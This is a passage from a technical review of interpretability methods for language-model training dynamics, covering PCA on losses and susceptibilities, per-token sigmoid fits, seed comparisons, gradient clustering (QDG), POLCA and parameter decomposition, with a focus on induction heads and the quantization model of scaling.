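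Other evidence suggests the pattern is not purely an artefact. Independent random walks in 10,000 dimensions would head in unrelated directions, yet models of different sizes followed similar paths in the same two-dimensional plot. Shared training data could explain some of that similarity, but it could not easily explain the difference between one-layer models and the rest.

The comparison with random walks has limits of its own. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of image classifiers, not to the losses of language models. In ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million parameters, the variances resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift, meaning a steady movement in one direction. Per-token losses need their own comparison, and several checks would help:

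- **Change the range of snapshots.** Dropping the four earliest of the 15 snapshots would move the turn of a random walk to about four times as many training steps. A real turn would stay where it was.
- **Simulate walks with matching steps.** These would take steps as long as the measured changes between snapshots, but in random directions. If they often turned as sharply at the same point, the observed turn would mean little.
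- **Measure angles in all 10,000 dimensions.** In a random walk, each change is at nearly a right angle to the one before. In a real change of course, successive changes would point in similar directions before the window and again after it, but the two directions would differ.
- **Move the phase change.** The altered architecture that Olsson and colleagues used to make induction easier brings the phase change forward in two-layer models. The turn should come earlier as well.

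The angle measurement is probably the most informative because it doesn't reduce the data to a plane. But it would not show which skill is responsible, so it would have to accompany the head ablations.

### PCA on susceptibilities

A newer approach applies PCA to a different quantity and avoids the problem of time order. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured how each token's loss responds to small changes in the weights of a single attention head. They took a trained model and repeatedly disturbed one head's weights at random, favouring disturbances that did little harm to the overall loss. For each disturbed version, they recorded the overall loss L and the loss ℓ on a particular token. The per-token susceptibility is, in outline,

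χ = −Cov(change in L, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Once the average over tokens has been subtracted, a negative χ means that disturbances which harm the model overall also tend to harm this token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive χ means that such disturbances tend to help the token, so the head was probably working against it, which they call suppression.

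The matrix now has one row per token and one column per head. All its values come from one finished model rather than a sequence of snapshots, so PCA cannot produce the misleading curve that such a sequence can create.

Baker and colleagues analysed a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer, sampling 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They counted a token as part of an induction pattern if it completed a pair that had already occurred in the context and if, in general text, the second token of that pair followed the first less than 5% of the time. They excluded pairs containing very frequent tokens such as "the" and "to".

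The first component was nearly uniform across heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second picked out induction, with positive weights on the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token, and negative weights on all the others. Among the tokens, it contrasted induction patterns with word endings. Baker and colleagues interpret this as the induction circuit expressing induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. The circuit appeared in the second component in all four models trained from different random starting points, and the result barely changed with new samples of tokens.

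But this component explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The first component explained 95.34% and 99.14%, because the heads in a layer respond to most tokens in much the same way. This component's share is small because the heads rarely differ, and it doesn't measure how much induction lowers the loss. In the loss-based plots, by contrast, induction coincides with the most conspicuous turn.

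Susceptibilities can't easily be converted into nats either. Baker and colleagues plotted them against the change in a token's loss after removing the head, for two heads on two datasets, and there was almost no correlation. They reasonably take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means that a strong susceptibility can't replace an ablation.

As a check, they ran another PCA on susceptibilities averaged over whole datasets at 29 points in training. The two induction heads appeared together in the third component, which explained 1.6% of the variance and also involved several heads in the first layer. This PCA follows the model through training, so the concern about random walks applies again.

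Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, instead analysed the tokens separately at several stages of the same model's training. As the induction circuit formed, the second component's share of variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. The average susceptibilities of these tokens rose slowly from about step 2,000, then rapidly from shortly before step 10,000.

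The same study unexpectedly found that tokens in long runs of spaces separated from the rest, apparently because the model had learned to count spaces. The choice of tokenizer probably made this separation more prominent. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) analyzed 780,000 susceptibility vectors from Pythia-14M and reported responses to hundreds of patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Two or three components cannot separate that many patterns, and Baker and colleagues had already expected PCA alone to be insufficient for larger models.

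## Fitting the learning curve of each token

PCA compresses thousands of losses into a few directions, which obscures individual tokens. The alternative is to plot the loss of each token instance separately against training time or model size. These curves directly test for the abrupt steps that the quantization model predicts.

Curve fitting uses the same raw data as PCA, the losses of many models or snapshots on a fixed set of token instances. The points on a curve over training all come from one model at different stages, while those on a curve over model size come from separately trained models, so chance differences between training runs add noise to each point.

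Researchers have no agreed definition of a sharp drop. A workable definition would set a minimum size in nats and a maximum width on a stated axis. It would also require the drop to last, because a loss that falls at one snapshot and rises again at the next is probably noise.

### Losses across seven model sizes

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al.) tracked the loss on about 10 million tokens across seven Pythia models. In the many curves inspected, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size and changed little elsewhere, but more often it fell at several sizes.

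Under the quantization model, a token whose loss drops only once is monogenic, and one whose loss drops repeatedly is polygenic, with a different quantum behind each drop. These labels mark the ends of a spectrum, since a token might depend on two quanta or on fifty. A single drop is not conclusive evidence that a token is monogenic, because two quanta that models learn at nearly the same size would also produce a single drop.

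In Pythia, many token losses at a given model size are near zero, and the rest are spread out with no second peak. Most of the mean loss comes from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. This rules out the simplest version of the quanta model, in which every token has the same high loss before its quantum is learned and the same low loss after, because the losses would then form two separate groups. It doesn't rule out quanta in general, since natural tokens start from different losses and end at different ones. For example, a token that is one of three equally likely continuations still has a loss of 1.1 nats when the language model has learned everything relevant.

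The size curves are also coarse. The seven models run from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), so each is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before. When the loss drops between two neighbouring models, we can't tell whether it falls abruptly or steadily between those sizes.

Selection is another problem, because the published examples of sharp and smooth curves are extreme cases. Across 10 million tokens and six gaps between models, a one-in-a-million chance fluctuation would turn up about 60 times. Michaud and his co-authors warned that their sharp drops might be noise and suggested training several models of each size from different random seeds. They also noted that the labels "monogenic" and "polygenic" make sense only if quanta exist.

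### One sigmoid per token

Wang and colleagues replaced inspection with curve fitting. They considered three possible sources of the power law in mean loss: the general dynamics of training, such as the optimiser and its schedule; a power law in each token's own loss; or a spread in the times at which different tokens improve. To test the last of these, they fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the loss of each token:

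ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The variable a is the position on the chosen axis, which can be training steps, amount of data or model size. The loss starts on a plateau at ℓ_post + Δ and ends on a lower one at ℓ_post. Three parameters describe the fall between them:

- Δ is the size of the drop in nats. The fit allows negative values, for tokens whose loss rises.
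- τ is the learning time, the point at which half of the drop has happened.
- λ is the sharpness. Doubling it halves the width of the drop.

The rate at which the loss falls is then

−dℓ/da ≈ (Δλ / 4) × sech²(λ(a − τ) / 2)

which Wang and colleagues call the token's learning pulse. The function sech² equals 1 at the centre and shrinks towards zero on both sides, so the pulse is a single hump with a height of Δλ/4. The area under it is Δ.

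Suppose a token's loss drops by 4 nats, from 5 to 1, with a learning time of 10 billion training tokens and a sharpness λ of 2 per billion tokens. Its pulse peaks at 4 × 2 / 4 = 2 nats per billion tokens. The loss is 4.5 nats at 9 billion tokens, 3 at 10 billion, and 1.5 at 11 billion. The middle 80% of a sigmoid drop takes 4.4/λ, which here is 2.2 billion tokens.

### From learning times to the loss curve

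To get from single tokens back to the mean loss, Wang and colleagues separated the timing of the drops from their shape. The learning-time spectrum, p(τ), gives the share of tokens with learning times near each point on the axis. The shared pulse, g, is the average of all the tokens' pulses after shifting each one so that its centre is at zero. If the pulses have similar shapes, the mean loss L falls at the rate

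−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

This operation is a convolution. It places a copy of the shared pulse at every learning time, scales each copy by the share of tokens that improve then, and adds the copies up. When the pulse is narrow compared with the features of the spectrum, the mean loss falls at a rate equal to the share of tokens learned per unit of training times their average drop in loss. If 1% of tokens have their learning times within a given billion training tokens, and they improve by 0.8 nats on average, the mean loss falls by about 0.008 nats over that billion.

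By the same reasoning, if the mean loss above its floor falls as a^−s, its rate of change falls as a^−(s+1), so the spectrum must fall as τ^−(s+1). This means that many tokens improve early and progressively fewer improve later.

Wang and colleagues tested this in more than 110 training runs, which used 1,178 days of processing time on A100 chips:

| Axis | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion tokens |
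| Data | 50 runs with a model of 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, each trained on 10 billion tokens | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

On the data and size axes, they tuned the training settings for each budget and used the best losses they could reach. The spectrum roughly followed a power law on all three axes. The rate of improvement reconstructed from the spectrum and the shared pulse also closely matched the measured rate. They repeated the test on models with 19 million parameters, using different data mixtures and two tokenizers. The reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the measured rate.

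The learning times also followed a sensible order. Frequent tokens came before rare ones, and tokens from books, papers and general web pages before tokens from code. Tokens that a model can predict from a few preceding words came before those that need a long context. The size and sharpness of the drops varied much less. For each type of text, the median drop was within 5% of the overall median, and the median sharpness within 16%.

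A synthetic experiment gives the best evidence that the spread of learning times shapes the mean loss. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths. When all lengths were equally common, the losses on individual answers still dropped one after another, but the mean loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. As the theory predicts, changing the mix of difficulties changed the shape of the mean loss curve. But each expression has one correct answer, which makes sharp drops much more likely than in ordinary text.

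### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues used learning times to choose training data. They fitted sigmoids to a billion tokens using snapshots of a model with 290 million parameters. They ranked the text samples by how many of their tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then restarted training at step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking samples and fewer of the low-ranking ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

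This shows that learning times measured in one run give useful information about another, but not that tokens improve abruptly. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues chose samples by fitting a power law to the loss of each whole sample and extrapolating it. The speed-up was about 12%, so a method based on smooth curves worked about as well as one based on steps.

The arithmetic task helps to explain where such gains come from. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to examples the model was about to learn, learning times moved earlier, but the pulses stayed about the same height, meaning the drops were about as large and sudden as before.

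### What a good sigmoid fit can show

Sigmoids fit gradual curves well too. If a token's loss falls in a straight line from 4 nats to 1 over a training run of 300 billion tokens, a sigmoid with plateaus at 5 and 0 nats, a learning time of 150 billion tokens and a sharpness of 0.0092 per billion stays within 0.09 nats of that line throughout. The noise in real token losses could easily hide a difference that small. Evidence that a token was learned abruptly therefore has to come from the fitted sharpness, not from how closely the sigmoid fits.

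Wang and colleagues report a median sharpness of 0.313, which means that the middle 80% of a typical drop takes 14 units of the training axis, though they do not state the unit. If it is a billion tokens, the typical drop takes about 5% of the run, which is localised but not instantaneous. They say they use the sigmoid as a simple way to extract each token's main drop, not as an exact law.

The successful reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either, because if the sigmoids follow the individual losses closely, their average has to follow the mean loss. Replacing all the separate pulses with one shared pulse does test whether the pulses are similar, but similar pulses would pass even if they were all gradual.

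Comparing the sigmoid with other shapes would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They argued from representative examples against power laws in individual tokens. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from OLMo-2 models. Its token curves were noisy and had no obvious common form, but power laws approximated a substantial fraction of them well.

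Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of axis. A drop that takes 2.2 billion tokens looks sudden on a linear axis covering a run of 300 billion. If the drop is centred at 3 billion tokens, it looks gradual on a logarithmic axis, because the number of training tokens more than doubles while it happens. If it is centred at 200 billion, the number grows by only 1% during the drop, which looks abrupt on either axis.

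The axis also determines what a sigmoid is. Replacing a with its logarithm in the formula turns the remaining part of the drop into

Δ / (1 + (a/τ)^k)

where k is the sharpness on the logarithmic axis. Well past the learning time, this expression falls as a^−k, which is a power law. A token could therefore look like a step to researchers who fit sigmoids on a logarithmic axis and like a power law to researchers who look only at the later part of training.

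Both shapes also miss changes of direction in a token's loss. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a million tokens through five training runs of a model with 124 million parameters. They fitted a curve of 25 straight pieces instead of a sigmoid because the losses on single tokens often had peaks and dips. They plotted the curve against the logarithm of the training step and measured how far the loss rose along it as well as how far it fell. A single sigmoid smooths over those rises. It also hides polygenic tokens. If the loss drops by 1 nat after 5 billion training tokens and by another nat after 50 billion, the fit must either ignore one drop or blur the two together.

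A better test would be to leave out some of the snapshots, fit one sigmoid, two sigmoids and a power law to the same tokens, and check which curve best predicts the missing losses. The comparison should then be repeated on a logarithmic axis. Wang and colleagues have released the losses of a million tokens and their fitting code, so other researchers can run this test without training a model.

### Do the drops recur in other training runs?

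Michaud and his co-authors proposed comparing random seeds as a test for noise. A seed sets a model's initial weights and often the order of its training data. Several such comparisons now exist, and at first sight their results conflict.

Wang and colleagues trained their step-axis model three times and found that the loss on a given token dropped at a similar time and in a similar way in every run, but they show this only for representative tokens. Chang and colleagues found across their million tokens that a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

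That figure combines timing with the general level of the loss, which is easier to reproduce. Average losses late in training correlated at 0.98 between runs. To measure timing alone, Chang and colleagues defined a token's age of acquisition as the point where its fitted curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest value. Age of acquisition correlated at 0.84 between runs, so the order of learning is mostly reproducible but far from fixed.

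Michaud's 2026 essay is less encouraging for discrete quanta. In a comparison of seeds for Pythia-160M, many apparent jumps turned into partial progress, as one would expect if some of the sharp drops in the original size curves reflected lucky or unlucky runs, a possibility raised in the 2023 paper. This is consistent with the agreement between runs that Chang and colleagues found, because gradual improvements can recur as reliably as sudden ones. Agreement between seeds shows that a token's curve depends more on the text than on chance, but not that the curve contains a step.

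Training runs that learn a skill at different times may still each learn it in a sudden step. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seeds of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one copying task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence with the digit that had followed it earlier. Within a run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive snapshots, but the jump came at quite different points in different runs. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

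This result shows a problem with averaging over seeds. Suppose the loss on a token drops suddenly by 3 nats in each of ten runs, at training steps spread evenly from 10,000 to 50,000. The average over the runs falls gradually across those 40,000 steps, although no single run improved gradually. A smooth average therefore can't rule out sudden drops within runs. Researchers need to look at the runs separately, or align them by when each one learned the token before averaging. Partial progress within single runs would be stronger evidence against an all-or-nothing skill, though a token that depends on several quanta could also stop at an intermediate loss.

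Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a related problem across model sizes. On some tasks, models trained with different seeds fell into two groups, those that had mastered the task and those that had not. The proportion in the successful group changed continuously as models grew. Depending on the seeds used, performance could appear to improve smoothly with size or to jump. The pattern remained under continuous measures of loss, so scoring answers as right or wrong was not its only cause.

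Baherwani and colleagues plotted probability instead of loss, and this choice still affects how sudden the jumps they found look. If the probability of the correct digit rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then to 0.1 and then to 1, the loss falls by 2.3 nats each time. On a plot of probability, the first two steps are barely visible and the last looks like the whole improvement.

Their snapshots also limit the precision. Pythia's developers saved a snapshot at the start, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and every 1,000 steps after that. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), one Pythia step processes 2.097 million tokens. Consecutive later snapshots are therefore 2.1 billion tokens apart, which is about the width of the drop in the worked example above. A jump between two of them could have happened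 almost instantly or built up steadily over a thousand steps.

### Whether the curves include the start of induction

In the copying task, models learn one example of repetition, sometimes late in training. The induction phase change happens earlier and is broader, and most of these curves are poorly suited to capturing it.

The size curves from Michaud and his co-authors come from fully trained models. If induction heads form early in all of these models, the curves can show that larger models use induction better, but not when a model first learns it. Wang and colleagues' comparison across model sizes has the same limitation, because every model had trained on 10 billion tokens and Olsson and colleagues found that the phase change was complete by about 5 billion.

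Curves over training are more promising, but they need snapshots from around the time the model learns the skill. For batches of Pythia's size, the formula from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider predicts that induction heads begin to form at about 820 million tokens, or around step 390. The nearest snapshots are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, which are too few to fit a sigmoid with four parameters. The 2023 paper evaluated four Pythia models at 143 snapshots each. If these were the evenly spaced ones, as the number suggests, the curves began at 2.1 billion tokens, after the expected onset. OLMo-2 is little better for this purpose because its first public snapshot is at 630 million tokens.

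In the 300-billion-token run by Wang and colleagues, the learning rate rose for the first 30 billion tokens, or 10% of training, and the phase change almost certainly happened then. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported would take up less than 1% of the data axis. The paper does not state the spacing of its snapshots, and its power law describes only training after the initial phase. The data axis starts at 1 billion tokens, so it may include the phase change at its lower end or miss the start of it.

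If a token's loss drops before the first snapshot, the recorded curve shows only the lower plateau, and a sigmoid fitted to it cannot recover the learning time. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in their arithmetic experiment, where the loss on the easiest answers had often begun to fall before the main observation window. Induction tokens could have the same problem in the language runs, and the paper does not analyse them separately. Its finding that tokens with long-range dependencies are learned late doesn't show when induction begins, because that group includes repeated names and everything else that requires a long context.

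Chang and colleagues have the best-placed snapshots. They saved 222 per run, starting at step 0 and spacing them more widely as training went on. Their batches held 256 sequences of 128 tokens. If the formula for induction heads applies to sequences that short, their onset comes at about 120 million tokens, or step 3,600. Snapshots there are only about 190 steps apart, or around 13 per doubling of training.

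By that stage, Chang and colleagues' models had gone through a phase of predicting tokens mainly by overall frequency, which peaked at about step 1,000. They then came to resemble models of two-word sequences, and later models of longer sequences. These stages overlap with the period in which induction should appear, so a drop near step 3,600 doesn't by itself identify an induction token. The contexts are also too short to contain much repetition, and the analysis sorted tokens by features such as frequency, context length and part of speech, not by whether an earlier pair in the context predicted them. Repeating it with longer documents and marking the tokens that an earlier pair predicted would show whether the losses on those tokens fall together, and how sharply.

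## Clustering tokens by gradients

A learning curve shows when the loss on a token fell, but not which skill made it fall. Two tokens can improve at the same point in training for unrelated reasons. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* therefore proposes grouping tokens by the parameters that a trained model relies on to predict them. Its method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), attempts to list a language model's quanta automatically. Michaud and his co-authors removed induction tokens from the data before clustering, even though induction looks like an ideal test for QDG because researchers already know roughly how the induction circuit works.

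### How QDG works

The gradient of a token's loss has one number for each model parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Two tokens' gradients should point in similar directions if the model uses the same parameters in the same way to predict them, and should barely overlap if it uses different parameters. QDG therefore treats similar gradients as a sign of a shared mechanism, though its inventors admit this is crude.

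They applied it to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back):

1. **Choose the tokens.** Take 10,000 token instances from the test set of the Pile on which the model's loss is below 0.1 nats, so that it gives the correct token a probability above 90%. If the model predicts a token badly, it may have no mechanism for that token to find. Michaud and his co-authors also guessed that tokens with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic.
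2. **Compute a gradient for each token.** Use only the parameters in the attention and MLP layers. The embedding parameters are numerous and may reflect which tokens go in and come out more than what the model computes. The layer-norm parameters, which rescale the model's vectors, seemed less informative in toy experiments.
3. **Normalise.** Scale every gradient to unit length, so that only its direction matters.
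4. **Compare every pair.** The dot product of two unit gradients is the cosine c of the angle between them. The angular similarity is 1 − arccos(c)/π, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
5. **Cluster.** Spectral clustering treats the tokens as a network with a link between every pair, weighted by similarity. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links give each token a set of coordinates, and tokens with strong links end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides them into 400 clusters.

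Unrelated tokens get a similarity of about 0.5, not zero, and two tokens with a cosine of 0.2 get only 0.56, so the clustering may have to find groups from small differences. The method also takes a lot of compute. Ten thousand tokens make about 50 million pairs, and comparing them took a few hours on an A100 chip even for this very small model. Doubling the number of tokens would quadruple the number of comparisons.

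### What the clusters contain

In one of the more impressive clusters, the model continues a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens are different numbers. In another, it predicts a newline in text with a fixed line length, which requires tracking the length of the lines. Most clusters are more mundane and contain a single repeated output token. Michaud and his co-authors inspected these and found that the model usually predicted the token for the same reason each time. In an interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud gave the examples of the "t" in "don't" and the comma after "however".

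Other clusters have no evident theme. The 2023 paper says that many clusters are coherent but gives no count, while *What do Language Models Learn and When?* says that quanta found this way often do not match interpretable skills. Some incoherent clusters are unavoidable because, as Michaud pointed out in the interview, the algorithm has to assign every token to a cluster, including tokens that belong with nothing else.

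For the same reason, QDG can't test whether skills are discrete. It would divide 10,000 gradients into 400 groups even if there were no natural boundaries between them. It also assigns each token to exactly one cluster, although the paper's curves over model size suggest that most tokens are polygenic. Michaud and his co-authors call the one-quantum assumption "likely unrealistic" and present the clusters as examples of skills for others to study.

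### The missing induction tokens

Before clustering, Michaud and his co-authors dropped every token that completed a three-token sequence already present in its context, a filter they describe as not very comprehensive. They did this because such tokens are common enough to get in the way of finding a diverse set of skills, and because QDG had trouble clustering them together in early experiments.

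The published clusters are not evidence for or against treating induction as one quantum. QDG's failure on induction tokens would count against that view if the method reliably grouped tokens by skill, but it could have failed for many other reasons, and the paper reports no results from those early experiments.

The paper does not explain the failure, so the explanations below are conjecture. The most plausible is that gradients depend too much on the identity of the correct token. For one weight matrix at one position, the gradient is the product of two vectors: the input to the matrix, and an error signal that comes back from the model's output. The cosine between two such gradients is then

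cosine of the inputs × cosine of the error signals

The error signal depends heavily on which token was correct. Suppose the inputs for two tokens have a cosine of 0.8. If the correct answers match and the error signals have a cosine of 0.9, the gradients have a cosine of 0.72. If the correct answers differ and the error signals have a cosine of 0.1, the gradients' cosine drops to 0.08. Leaving out the output embedding's own gradients does not remove this dependence, because the error signal is still backpropagated through that embedding. A real transformer sums the products of inputs and error signals over many positions, but the same tendency would explain why most clusters have a single correct token repeated throughout.

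Induction is hard to group by clustering gradients because it can copy any token. A model that copies "Vance" in one document and "Potter" in another may use the same heads both times, but the error signals and the vectors that the heads copy differ. The number cluster shows that QDG can sometimes group tokens with different answers, although numbers probably already have similar output vectors.

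Confidence may cause a separate problem. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can differ greatly from how much a component contributes. The sensitivity of an attention weight a to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the head gives half its attention to a position and about 0.01 when it gives 99%. An induction head that attends almost entirely to the right position could therefore add little to the gradient. QDG selects the tokens on which the model is most confident, and normalising the gradient then magnifies whatever else it contains.

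Induction tokens might also be split across clusters for simpler reasons. A model may predict "York" after "New" partly because the pair appeared earlier and partly because it has memorised the phrase, so the token could be grouped with other instances of "York" instead. If a fifth of the sample were induction tokens, there would be 2,000 of them, while the average cluster holds 25, so an algorithm set to find 400 clusters might well break them up.

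Alternatively, induction might be several skills. To distinguish this from the explanation about output tokens, one could compare the gradients of induction tokens that have the same correct answer with those that have different answers, then do the same for tokens that don't involve induction. If induction has a common effect on gradients, pairs of induction tokens with different answers should still have more similar gradients than non-induction pairs with different answers.

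In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Michaud and his co-authors ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. They mention no induction filter for that run. They required a loss below one bit, which means the model gave the correct token a probability above 50%. One cluster consists of nouns that had appeared earlier in the story. The five printed examples are a sunflower, a door, a wagon, some swans and a letter. In four of them, the word just before the noun had also come before it earlier, as in "the letter", so induction could have contributed. But "the" comes before many nouns in any story, so matching on that word alone can't determine which noun to copy.

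Clustering by gradients can sometimes group repeated words that have different correct answers. This is weak evidence for an induction cluster, because the examples are all nouns after "the" or "his" in very uniform text. The model may also have a broader skill for recalling what a story is about.

### Do cluster sizes measure use frequency?

If each cluster were one quantum, the number of tokens in it would estimate how often the quantum is used. Cluster size plotted against rank on logarithmic axes should then follow a line with a slope of −(α + 1). Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 predicts a slope of −1.08.

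Because the right number of clusters is unknown, Michaud and his co-authors repeated the clustering with many different numbers, plotted the curves together and measured the slope of their shared outer edge. The slope was −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. They concluded that the result was very roughly compatible with the theory. Michaud called the curve "pretty messy" in the interview.

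The sample was probably too small to support a precise answer. If 1,000 quanta followed the predicted power law exactly, the 100th would account for about 12 of the 10,000 tokens and the 1,000th for about one. The far end of the measured range therefore depends on clusters of one or two tokens. The sample also excludes induction tokens and tokens with a loss above 0.1 nats, so even perfect clustering would give frequencies among easy tokens rather than in text as a whole.

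The calibration tests are more informative because the right answer was known. Michaud and his co-authors ran QDG on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, the artificial task with built-in quanta, using 10,000 examples that the network had mastered. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different ones. But the clusters gave a slope of about −1.1, when the true slope was −1.4. This made the distribution too flat, as if the method had broken up the largest groups or merged small ones. The error is larger than 0.2, and it arose on data that satisfies the theory's assumptions far better than language does.

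A simulation without a network gave each of 1,000 imaginary subtasks a random central gradient and added noise to produce the gradients of individual tokens. The results looked most like those from language when the gradients had 1,000 dimensions and the noise was twice as large as the spread between subtasks. At that noise level, the gradients of two tokens from the same subtask have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. The slope of the outer edge still tracked the true slope as it varied from −0.8 to −1.5, with errors of around 0.2.

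An error of that size makes the slope too imprecise for estimating induction's share. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, so an uncertainty of 0.2 either way puts α between 0.04 and 0.44. Under the quantization model's formula, the most used quantum would then apply to between 4% and 35% of tokens.

### Splitting a token's loss before clustering

A method that allows a token to depend on several skills has to divide that token's loss among them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) does this with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). QDG uses one finished model, whereas POLCA tracks a model through training and measures how much of each token's change in loss came from movement in a particular direction in parameter space.

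Kangaslahti and colleagues first find the direction in which the loss surface curves most steeply at regular intervals during training, excluding any part of it that earlier directions already cover. They then drop any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run, because some directions only reflect the model bouncing back and forth.

Between two snapshots, the part of a token's change in loss that belongs to direction b is approximately

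(b · g)(b · Δθ) + ½ λ (b · Δθ)²

Here g is the gradient of the token's loss, Δθ is the change in all the parameters between the snapshots, and λ is the curvature of the token's loss along b. Computing λ separately for each token would take too much compute, so it is estimated from the curvature over the whole dataset.

A token's loss might fall by 2 nats for each unit the model moves along one direction and rise by 1 nat for each unit along another. If the model moves 0.5 units along the first and 0.3 along the second, the contributions are −1.0 and +0.3 nats, ignoring curvature. The ordinary learning curve would show only the net fall of 0.7 nats.

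Adding up the contributions over time gives each token a separate curve for each direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues remove QDG's two most artificial constraints when they cluster these curves. They cluster one direction at a time, so a token can belong to different clusters in different directions, and they use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that can leave outliers unclustered.

#### Carrying digits

POLCA was tested on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each answer has four digits, and some digits require carrying a one from the column to the right. The test set had 1,250 sums, or 5,000 answer digits.

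When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, the clusters largely matched the position of the digit in the answer, because the model learned different positions at different times. Carrying did not show up. In the best cluster, 51% of the digits involved a carry, which is hardly better than chance, since random digits produce a carry into the tens column 45% of the time. POLCA recovered it:

| What they clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
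|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change from 50 single parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because POLCA produces a set of clusters for each of up to 50 directions and the table reports the best cluster, while the ordinary loss curves are clustered only once. But the extra attempts cannot explain the whole difference, since the best cluster reached only 66% when Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered squared gradients along the same directions. The 97% cluster was also reasonably complete, containing 74% of the relevant carries that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers.

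Random directions isolated carries surprisingly well, so much of the benefit seems to come from splitting the loss along any direction. The choice of direction mattered far more for finding late breakthroughs, which came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. A breakthrough is defined as the point where a curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 35.5% of clusters with late breakthroughs therefore may not all have changed suddenly.

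#### Wikipedia

The language experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters and 12,600 test tokens from English Wikipedia. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only breakthroughs very early in training and one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens. POLCA revealed a wider range of grammatical patterns. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the losses on appositive phrases (such as "the capital" in "Paris, the capital, …") and on similar phrases in lists changed with opposite signs.

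Of 30 directions, 26 lowered the average loss, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. A program produced these labels by tagging the part of speech of each token and of the three before it. This procedure would miss induction even if POLCA had isolated it perfectly, because part-of-speech tags don't record whether a token repeats an earlier sequence.

The training run may well include the start of induction. The model trained on 115 million tokens in batches of 64 sequences, each 128 tokens long. For batches of that size, the formula from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider predicts that induction heads begin to form at about 50 million tokens, or step 6,100 of 14,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured losses every 200 steps, often enough to see this happen. The learning rate was very low for such a small model, which could have delayed the onset. One way to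 check is to mark the tokens that complete a repeat of an earlier pair and see whether they cluster along any direction.

POLCA's results are in nats, so it could in principle estimate induction's share of the loss reduction as well as its share of tokens. But a few dozen directions out of millions may miss part of the change, and one direction may mix several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that directions that aren't at right angles might separate skills more cleanly, and they consider the best choice an open question. Using POLCA on larger models would also require a less compute-intensive way to find the directions, and probably fewer snapshots.

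### Several mechanisms for one token

Parameter decomposition goes further and splits up the model's weights. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition was an earlier version, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more scalable successor. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

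The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs for each token. Training reduces the number needed per token while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded subcomponents is partly or fully removed. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the removals that change the output most.

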